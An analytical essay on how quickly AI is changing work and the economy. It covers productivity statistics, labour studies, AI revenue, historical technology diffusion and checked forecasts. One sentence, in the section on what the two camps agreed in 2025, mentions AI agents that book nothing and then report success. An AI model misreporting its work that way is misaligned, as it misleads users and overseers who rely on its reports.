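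The three years also ended just as coding agents became able to finish tasks lasting hours, so the survey doesn't cover what those agents have done since. And executives may be wrong about productivity, as the programmers in METR's study were when they thought AI had sped them up.

### Productivity and the J-curve

National productivity figures divide a country's output by the hours people work, so they don't depend on anyone's impressions. But they also reflect everything besides AI that changes output or hours, and economists disagree about how to isolate AI's effect.

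The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, writing in the Financial Times in February 2026, estimated that US productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He saw this as the start of AI's productivity gains, but he made the estimate before the government had published full-year figures. About a month later, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint still found no clear productivity surge across the economy. The entrepreneur Stephen Messer, who runs an AI company and so has reason to want a surge, agreed in October. He wrote in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) that the productivity statistics show "almost nothing".

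A rough calculation shows why the dispute is hard to settle. AI's contribution to a year's productivity growth is approximately

*rise in the share of working hours that involve AI × productivity gain in those hours*

Suppose the share of work hours in which people use AI rises from 2 to 5 percent in a year, and AI makes those hours a third more productive. AI then adds one percentage point to growth, a large increase. If the share rises only from 2 to 3 percent, AI adds a third of a point. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy can easily hide a change that small, or produce a similar one.

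Messer notes that the largest technology companies spent more than $300 billion in 2025 on data centers, chips and power. That spending raises GDP that year, even if no hospital or law firm ever becomes more productive as a result. GDP growth during a construction boom is therefore poor evidence that AI is already doing much of the economy's work.

Optimists explain weak productivity figures with the *productivity J-curve*, which Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. When firms adopt a major technology, they spend time redesigning their work and retraining staff. Statisticians mostly don't count this investment as output, so measured productivity dips or stays flat at first, then rises steeply once the investment starts to raise output.

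Suppose an insurer's 100 claims staff settle 100,000 claims a year. The insurer assigns ten of them for a year to build a process in which AI assesses photographs of damaged cars and pays routine claims at once, rather than keeping every layer of approval and using AI to speed up the paperwork, as such companies usually do. The other 90 settle 90,000 claims, so measured productivity across all 100 falls 10 percent. If the new process is worth as much as the 10,000 missing claims, total output has not fallen. The next year all 100 settle 130,000 claims, and measured productivity rises 44 percent. That figure overstates the gain because it includes the return on work that the previous year's figure left out.

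Messer cites a 2025 Census Bureau working paper that found this pattern in early industrial uses of AI, so the J-curve has some evidence behind it. But a technology with little effect would also produce a flat line for several years. One way to tell the two apart is to look for the uncounted investment. There are signs of it at the heaviest-spending firms but hardly any at the median firm, which spends $16 a month per employee. A firm that hasn't begun to reorganize hasn't started the J-curve. James Landay of Stanford told the Wall Street Journal that he expects big changes in organizations to take five to ten years, "not the next two or three".

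### Jobs

AI could also affect employment before it affects productivity, if employers stop hiring people for work they expect AI to do. The clearest effects so far are on young workers, and even those are disputed.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes in pay and hours between people who had adopted chatbots and similar people who had not. They found no noticeable effect on either, and the estimates ruled out an average effect larger than a percent or two. This is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on people who already had jobs, but it doesn't show what happened to graduates who weren't hired.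 The records also end in 2024, before AI agents were very useful.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement…*, found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The size of any fall in employment in the most exposed jobs depends on what happened in the less exposed ones. If employment there had stayed level, the gap would mean a 19 percent fall. If it had grown by 10 percent, the fall would be about 11 percent.

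Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs controls for anything that affects all young people equally, such as a recession, but not for things that hit the exposed jobs harder. Software companies, for instance, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no fall in total employment. This would happen if employers hired fewer beginners and kept everyone else, but also if the industries that use AI most were in a downturn unrelated to AI.

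Statistics Canada found less evidence that AI is reducing youth hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). That points to a cause other than AI, at least in Canada. It doesn't refute the American result, which rests on the difference between jobs with more and less exposure to AI, but it is a good reason not to blame AI for all the trouble graduates have finding work.

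Employers report few job cuts from AI. In the Census Bureau's survey last winter, two-thirds of firms with AI mainly used it to help people with their tasks, and 2 percent said it had reduced jobs, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Among the small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 6 percent had cut staff because of it and 5 percent had added some.

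These studies suggest it is fairly likely that AI has so far had a modest effect on entry-level hiring, and very unlikely that it has had a large effect on total employment. They are weaker evidence about the autumn of 2026, because the models by then were much better than those most of the workers studied had used.

### Revenue that grew twelvefold in a year

The best evidence that AI is spreading fast is how much customers pay for it. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Businesses don't sustain a twelvefold increase in spending on something they find useless.

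But in Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent, the best sign yet of heavy spending outside engineering. A reader of Ramp's newsletter suggested that some of the biggest spenders may be building AI into products they sell to other firms. If so, the benefits reach more businesses than the payment records show.

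Revenue growth has also slowed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated from the monthly pattern that revenue barely grew between July and September. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as in September and almost 20 percent below its target, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. In November, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that AI progress had doubled.

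Falling prices explain a good part of the weak growth in AI revenue. Ramp found that the average price of a million tokens fell 21 percent in a single month while AI spending rose 1.65 percent, which implies that customers bought nearly 30 percent more tokens for about the same money. Revenue can therefore stall while use grows quickly. However, more tokens don't mean proportionately more useful work, and spending by engineering teams has fallen from its summer peak even though better models are available. NDTV Profit links OpenAI's shortfall mostly to the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2.

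Patel argued in December 2025 that low AI revenue was evidence of weak models and that slow diffusion didn't explain it. Companies constantly take the risk of hiring people, even though they can't easily tell who is good. Using copies of a proven AI would be much less risky. If such an AI could do the work of a knowledge worker, Patel thought, companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for it.

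According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei expects companies to adopt AI quickly but not instantly, because even an excellent product has to be sold to a company in stages. Anthropic's growth fits this description better than it fits instant adoption or the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Amodei's forecast that tenfold annual growth would start to level off during 2026 has also held up.

Patel's comparison is still persuasive. OpenAI and Anthropic now have combined annualized revenue of nearly $120 billion. If the world's knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, which is within Patel's range, that revenue equals 0.4 percent of their pay. Slow purchasing explains part of the gap, since lawyers outside OpenAI could buy the same agent as lawyers inside it but mostly hadn't. But an agent that fails most freelance projects would not replace many freelancers even if every client bought it.

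### What people will want more of

The economist Diane Coyle doubts that revenue or capability is the right guide to AI's effect on growth. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), a December 3 essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy, she argues that growth comes from meeting needs that people value, and that a problem stops driving growth once technology has solved it. In the mid-nineteenth century, a worker needed about three hours to earn an hour of good reading light; by the late twentieth, it took less than half a second. Electricity made the modern economy possible, yet generating it accounts for only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing accounts for 0.5 percent.

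Coyle expects AI to follow the same path. As thinking work becomes cheap, its share of the economy will shrink, and people will spend more on things such as trust, relationships and handmade goods. This argument resembles Baumol's cost disease, but Coyle attributes the limit to what people want, while Baumol attributed it to what is hard to produce.

The electricity example counts against expecting AI companies' revenue to keep pace with AI's importance, and against forecasts that treat extra capability as extra growth. It doesn't support the view that AI will matter little, since few technologies have changed life more than electricity. In the most extreme Anthropic scenario Coyle discusses, GDP grows 15.4 percent a year. At that rate it would double in less than five years, so people would have to find twice as much worth paying for. More apps that nobody downloads wouldn't count toward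 that, but cures for common diseases certainly would, and Coyle accepts that AI could greatly speed up discovery in health.

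## How long earlier technologies took to change the economy

American factories began using electric motors around 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Skeptics expect a similar delay with AI, however good the technology turns out to be.

### Electricity and the old factories

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of a technology that was slow to change the economy. In the late 1980s, economists could not understand why computers had done so little for productivity. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, replied that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. In 1899, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison's first power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another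 20 years to reach 50 percent.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what the motors had to replace. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, so these had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant moving materials back and forth. The shafts turned all day even when only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

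The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the shafts they already had. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they replaced, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. In many large plants steam was still cheaper, so their owners had little reason to switch.

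The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that architects could then leave out the heavy overhead line shafts and design lighter, single-story factories. Managers could arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them. But an owner with a sound steam-era building would have had to abandon it to get the full benefit. Some older plants kept using motors to turn line shafts until the 1960s.

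By 1929 electric motors provided about 78 percent of the power for factory machinery. According to Devine's study, manufacturing output rose 64 percent during the 1920s, while hours worked fell 5 percent. *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that output per unit of labor and capital combined grew less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then more than 5 percent a year after 1919.

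The timing fits David's explanation but doesn't prove it. Congress restricted immigration in the early 1920s, for instance, which gave employers another reason to save labor. Still, the new factory layouts probably couldn't have worked without small motors. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's terms, the Taftville mill had a point solution, much like the law firm with a drafting chatbot.

### Computers and measured adoption lags

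In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation now known as the *Solow paradox*. US productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, about 20 years after the first personal computers, and stayed high for about a decade. This was a large gain by ordinary standards but nothing like an industrial revolution. Some economists doubt that computers and electricity spread in comparable ways, though *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends David's parallel between the two with further evidence.

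Two examples can't establish how long technologies usually take. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They used the growth in each technology's use to estimate its *adoption lag*, the time between its invention and its adoption in a country. Steamships, for example, date from a 1788 patent, and the later growth of the American merchant fleet fits adoption in 1813, a lag of 25 years.

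The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 45 years. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35. These figures overstate the wait in rich countries, because they cover the whole world and the United States and Britain adopted most technologies much earlier than other countries. The method is also rough. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their estimates, which implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

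The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shortened steadily for 200 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, with very large differences between technologies.

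| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The figures depend heavily on the starting date and measure. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a General Motors prototype, although people were driving electric cars in the 1890s. For 4G they count everyone who lives within reach of a network, including people who don't use it. But solar power and electric cars are good evidence that a recent invention can still spread slowly if it is expensive or needs a lot of new equipment.

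The main problem with applying these lags to AI is that they measure when a technology arrives, and chatbots have already arrived almost everywhere. The factories David studied had motors for decades before they gained much from them. The wait between arrival and full use may not have shortened nearly as much as the wait for arrival. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use technologies about half as intensively as rich countries do. Among inventions made before 1990, that gap was wider for newer technologies, even though they arrived sooner.

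### The radiologists who kept their jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than radiologists could. The New York Times reported that in 2025 the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that US training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and that radiologists earned about 48 percent more than in 2015.

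Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading scans. Much of the rest went to talking with patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Many of the AI tools looked for only one condition in one kind of scan, so a hospital would have needed dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work.

Faster reading also led doctors to order more scans, as hospitals had already seen when they replaced film with digital images. Radiologists got through scans faster, and imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. If AI took over all the reading at a hospital with ten radiologists, the remaining 64 percent of their work would need 6.4 of them. If scans and the other work then both rose by 60 percent, the hospital would need 10.2 radiologists.

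Demand can't rise like that forever, and more scans wouldn't create jobs for radiologists if AI could do the rest of the work too. Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His failed forecast suggests that automating the best-known part of a job can leave the number of jobs intact. It is weaker evidence that hospitals are slow to adopt technology that works, since the forecast failed partly because the tools weren't good enough to replace a radiologist. Narayanan makes the same argument about programming in an interview with Persuasion, saying that AI now writes most code but the number of software engineers is still growing.

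### From a desert race to 15 cities

Self-driving cars took 15 years to get from an impressive demonstration to a driverless service open to the public. In 2005 five vehicles drove themselves around a 132-mile desert course in a race organized by the US Defense Department. Google started its own project in 2009, and in 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of the Phoenix metropolitan area.

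Driverless taxi service then grew very fast for a while. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Three years ago driverless taxis operated in two American cities. *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026) reports that Waymo now serves 15 metropolitan areas with about 4,000 cars.

Waymo's growth rate since the spring is less clear. The company first announced 500,000 weekly rides in March, and its latest published figure is the same, although it has added five metropolitan areas. At the earlier pace, it would have passed a million weekly rides by now. Data from California's regulator show some growth. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts the state's September total at 1,528,823 rides, or about 357,000 a week.

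Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate that San Francisco and Los Angeles together have more than 2,100 Waymo cars, a little over half the fleet. If the cars elsewhere were even half as busy as those in the two cities, Waymo was giving more than 500,000 rides a week by September.

However, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. In November, Waymo also took its cars off all US freeways after several traffic incidents, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*. Competition may help the technology spread, since Tesla now offers driverless rides in eight cities and charged about 40 percent less per mile this summer.

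Self-driving cars were slow to arrive and have since spread quickly, but so far only on a small scale. The United States has more than 280 million vehicles, and Waymo has 4,000. Each additional car costs money to build, clean and charge, which limits how quickly even perfect driving software could spread but wouldn't limit an AI bookkeeper.

Developers spent most of the 15 years before the Phoenix service making the cars safe enough, and people used them readily once they could. The history of self-driving cars therefore supports the skeptics' doubts about reliability more than their doubts about adoption.

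### AI as a normal technology

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't mean it is unimportant. They divide the spread of a technology into three stages. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, creating a better language model is *invention*, building a legal research tool with it is *innovation*, and getting law firms to use the tool is *diffusion*.

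Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in passages quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Invention slows because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and the growing number of papers can make unfashionable ideas harder to notice.

Innovation is slow where mistakes do serious damage and developers can't simulate the work. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developers had to make them safer before letting them practice on more roads, and this took more than 20 years.

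Diffusion depends on how quickly people, organizations and laws change, and it is slowest where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 examples of software being used to predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as which defendants will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used a transformer, the architecture behind language models.

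The skeptics' best example of why caution is reasonable is a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals will be right to wait for independent trials of the next such tool, even though waiting delays adoption.

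Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on the limits to invention in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of economic change depends mostly on how quickly people and organizations change. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient while there is time.

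This version is easier to defend after a year in which AI improved quickly at mathematics. It is consistent with their 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, where they say their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because AI produces benefits and harms only when people deploy it. But it also means that advances in AI's abilities could not refute their argument without fast changes in how people and companies work.

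The label "normal technology" has also become a little strained. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points to an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. A company run that way would be normal only in the sense that electric light was, as a major change that people came to take for granted.

Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion without examining AI in much detail. His Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means general-purpose technology) argues that steam, electricity and personal computers each took decades to change the economy because firms had to reorganize and make other investments to benefit from them. He also counts four booms since 1900 in stocks and enthusiasm for automation. The first three ended in about 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the current one to end the same way.

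The economist Andrew McAfee expects generative AI to have its effects sooner, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that making money with AI takes much more than that, and that many firms have struggled to do it. His approach guards well against hype, since enthusiasts can always find a reason why this time is different. But he says he doesn't need to follow the technical details, so he would make the same forecast whether AI could only write emails or could run a company, and he would miss any important difference between AI and steam.

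### What might make AI spread faster

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focused too much on the most cautious users. To adopt a sepsis tool, a hospital has to hold meetings, pay for software, connect it to patient records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can just open ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

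These numbers count anyone who uses AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project also concedes that hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis. Doctors quickly adopted AI for advice they could ignore, but hospitals have been slow to automate an alarm that staff have to act on. Quick adoption by doctors doesn't refute slow adoption by hospitals, and AI would have to take over many of these more serious decisions to transform medicine.

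AI also needs less new equipment than electricity did. A factory owner had to buy motors and eventually a new building, but an office can use AI on the computers it already has, and one data center serves thousands of offices. This removes a major cause of the delay David described. Needing less equipment in offices doesn't help much with physical work, and the AI Futures Project accepts that factories will face more obstacles if they have to install robots.

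The most important difference may be that AI can help with its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to an insurer's records, convert old files and draft a training course for the staff. Suppose the insurer needs ten years to rebuild its business around AI, half for technical work and half for negotiations with regulators, unions and customers. If AI made the technical work ten times faster, the whole process would still take five and a half years. The insurer could go much faster only if AI also shortened the negotiations. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to do this by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

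New firms could avoid some of the rebuilding. A new insurer has no layers of approval to remove, just as a new factory in 1920 had no old drive shafts to replace. The insurer still has to get a license and win customers. Even if such firms started with 1 percent of the market and doubled their share every year, which would be remarkably fast for insurance, they would take five years to reach 32 percent.

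The AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary firms matter most. Its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies can use their own models to build far better ones, how quickly ordinary firms adopt the current models matters little. Those AI companies have adopted AI quickly. Computers also helped engineers design better computers, but people still had to do most of the research, so electricity and computing are poor guides to what happens if AI takes over that research.

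The historical record is a better guide to the rest of the economy. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a wait as long as the one for personal computers would last until the early 2040s, and one as long as electricity's until the early 2060s. Technologies now arrive faster, so the earlier date is the better starting point, and AI's help with its own adoption is a reason to go earlier still. But these are only two cases, and in both, people had to do all the work of adoption. The clearest sign that AI had broken the pattern would be ordinary insurers and hospitals, not just AI companies, reorganizing in a year or two as thoroughly as factories did in the 1920s.

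## Forecasts, and how the skeptics' predictions have fared

People on both sides have published predictions with dates, and some can now be checked. Skeptics have often been wrong about what AI would be able to do, but they have been right much more often about how soon it would change work and the economy.

### Predictions about ability

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis posted *A Bear Case*, an unusually specific skeptical forecast, on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to be a smaller step than GPT-4.5, and its successors to bring "nothing paradigm-shifting". Ruthenis also predicted that reinforcement learning would not carry over much to work that is hard to check, and that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading, for example because scientists had chosen a problem they knew to be easy and then picked the right answer from a long list.

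GPT-5 did disappoint many people, but the prediction about its successors looks wrong, and the prediction about discoveries has failed in mathematics. People still choose which theorems to attempt, but Millennium Prize problems are known to be hard, and a proof checker can verify a proof without relying on a reader's goodwill.

Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but wrote in *A Bear Case* that if it did, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions". AI has not solved mathematics, but it has progressed far enough that the other predictions now need a new argument. Ruthenis also guessed that somebody would find a better approach to AI within 5 to 15 years, and that by default everyone would die within a year of that.

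In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptical response to forecasts of rapid change, Lunt also predicted no important scientific breakthroughs from AI. Lunt later said that AI would get credit only for a discovery it made by itself. Whether the prediction holds under that rule depends on how much human help is allowed, but it is getting hard to defend.

Other skeptics' predictions did better. In 2023 Grant Sanderson told Patel that an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be one more benchmark, not the arrival of AGI, and this proved correct when AI reached gold-medal level in 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

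Marcus graded his own predictions, and it is easy to be right when predicting that something won't happen this year. Someone who predicts this every year for 20 years and is wrong only in the last scores 95 percent but misses the one event that mattered. Enthusiasts' forecasts don't deserve more trust. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls checking the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022 and finding that both their reasoning and their results were generally wrong.

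Forecasts that extrapolate a trend have sometimes been too cautious. In CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator* (2025), a talk at an MIT research center, a speaker assumed that METR's time horizons would keep doubling every seven months. At that rate, models would be able to complete a full day's work, with a 50% success rate, in early 2027. Public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026.

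| Date | Who | Claim about ability | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sanderson | Olympiad gold will not mean AGI | Right |
| March 2025 | Ruthenis | FrontierMath will probably fall by the end of 2025 | Late: 98 percent on its hardest tier by September 2026 |
| March 2025 | Ruthenis | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | Wrong |
| March 2025 | Ruthenis | Reinforcement learning will not carry far beyond checkable work | Partly right: writing still lags, but unfamiliar games do not |
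| 2025 | CBMM speaker | Models will do a day's work half the time by early 2027 | Too slow, on METR's software tasks |
| 2025 | Karpathy | This will be the decade of agents, not the year | Too slow for coding, open for other work |
| Around the start of 2026 | Marcus | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Holding |

### Predictions about work and the economy

Here the enthusiasts have mostly expected progress too soon. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He says this did happen at Anthropic but not yet across the industry. Mowshowitz, who agrees with him about much else, calls the prediction clearly wrong.

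Longer-range growth forecasts cannot be fully checked yet. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. Aschenbrenner thought annual growth of 30 percent or more was possible by the end of the decade. Goldman Sachs expected widespread adoption to raise world output by 7 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year.

| Date | Who | Claim about use or economic effect | Outcome so far |
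|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton | AI will outdo radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, so stop training them | Wrong about the date |
| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Growth of 30 percent a year is possible by the end of the decade | Not due, and no sign of it |
| January 2025 | Altman | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | Late, and mainly in software |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | Right at Anthropic by his account, wrong overall |
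| March 2025 | Ruthenis | Talk of programmers becoming ten times as productive is greatly overstated | Right in the workplace studies |
| March 2025 | Ruthenis | Companies that replace staff with AI in mass layoffs will lose to those that don't | Untested |

These are well-known predictions, not a random sample, so a success rate calculated from them would be unreliable. Comparing the tables is still useful because it shows that Ruthenis was wrong about AI's ability in mathematics but right about programmers' productivity, as one would expect if skill is slow to turn into output. Skeptical arguments that relied on AI staying weak have failed, but those that relied on slow adoption have not.

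Some skeptics have said what would change their minds. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents can now do much more in a browser than when he set that test. But users of the best agents still write and save instructions for recurring jobs and check the results, so the test probably hasn't been passed.

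### What the two camps agreed on in 2025

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in Asterisk that November. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

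Both sides used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology that spread gradually until strong AGI existed. If developers built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the normal-technology view would have failed. Both sides thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. They also thought the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with AI unable to discover new science independently.

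They also expected AI to keep failing at everyday tasks. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. This is weaker than predicting that it will fail, since people can be unsurprised by something they think is unlikely. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight, but would not get distracted, book nothing and then report success. The *AI 2027* team thought such faults would probably disappear within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer, and thought people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

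Some of the statement's predictions have held up better than others. Both sides thought AI might match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, even on ARC-AGI-3, and progress there is ahead of that schedule. They also expected partial automation to speed up AI research "but not dramatically so", which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled. The prediction about independent discovery already looks doubtful, at least for mathematics. It is still unclear whether AI can reliably book the flight to Paris, because GPT-6.2 Sol scored 82 percent on a browsing test, and failing at nearly one booking in five would be unacceptable for a travel agent.

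Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project, on the other side of the debate, has changed its position more. A year after saying that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029, it gives AGI of that kind a substantial chance of arriving in 2027.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel's case is more surprising, because he had supplied one of the skeptics' best arguments. In December 2025 he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term", mainly because models lacked continual learning. Early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at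 least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this plausible as early as 2027.

Progress in mathematics changed his mind, though not because he thinks skill at proofs spreads by itself. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. This autumn one took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Two years earlier he had asked Amodei why models that knew so many fields never made discoveries by connecting them. Models now do this routinely.

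Toby Ord objects that proof is only part of mathematics, and he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of study. But Patel argues that since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, it may not need them to do a great deal of AI research either.

Patel then argues that the kind of work AI does well is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a long list of settled conjectures helps with that only indirectly. An AI company wants a training recipe that measurably works, even if nobody can explain why. His example is the transformer, a model design introduced in a 2017 paper. Researchers already had the idea of attention, which lets a model relate distant parts of a text, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An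 AI system that kept combining known ideas might find many such inventions.

This is a good argument about AI research, but testing a training recipe ties up expensive chips, and a trick that helps a small model may not help a large one. Models are also still worse than experienced researchers at choosing between research proposals.

The argument is weaker on the step from AI research to every other field. In his later reply to objections, Patel still said that missing learning abilities limit what models can do at work, so his forecast depends on automated researchers finding a way to supply those abilities. The mathematics results make rapid research more plausible, but they are not evidence that it will solve this problem.

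### Forecasts of different events

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people who compare AI timelines often mean different things. One person means when the first system has some ability, another when that system affects the physical world, and a third when people can no longer control events.

| Forecaster, November 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 within a year |
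| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have AI alone than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion brings AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50 percent before 2029 |
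| Erdil | The same | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Only forecasts of the same event are directly comparable. Erdil's two forecasts are consistent with each other, because a median of 2040 allows for a much earlier date if research accelerates sharply. The table includes no forecasts of economic growth or of when an ordinary hospital will have reorganized around AI.

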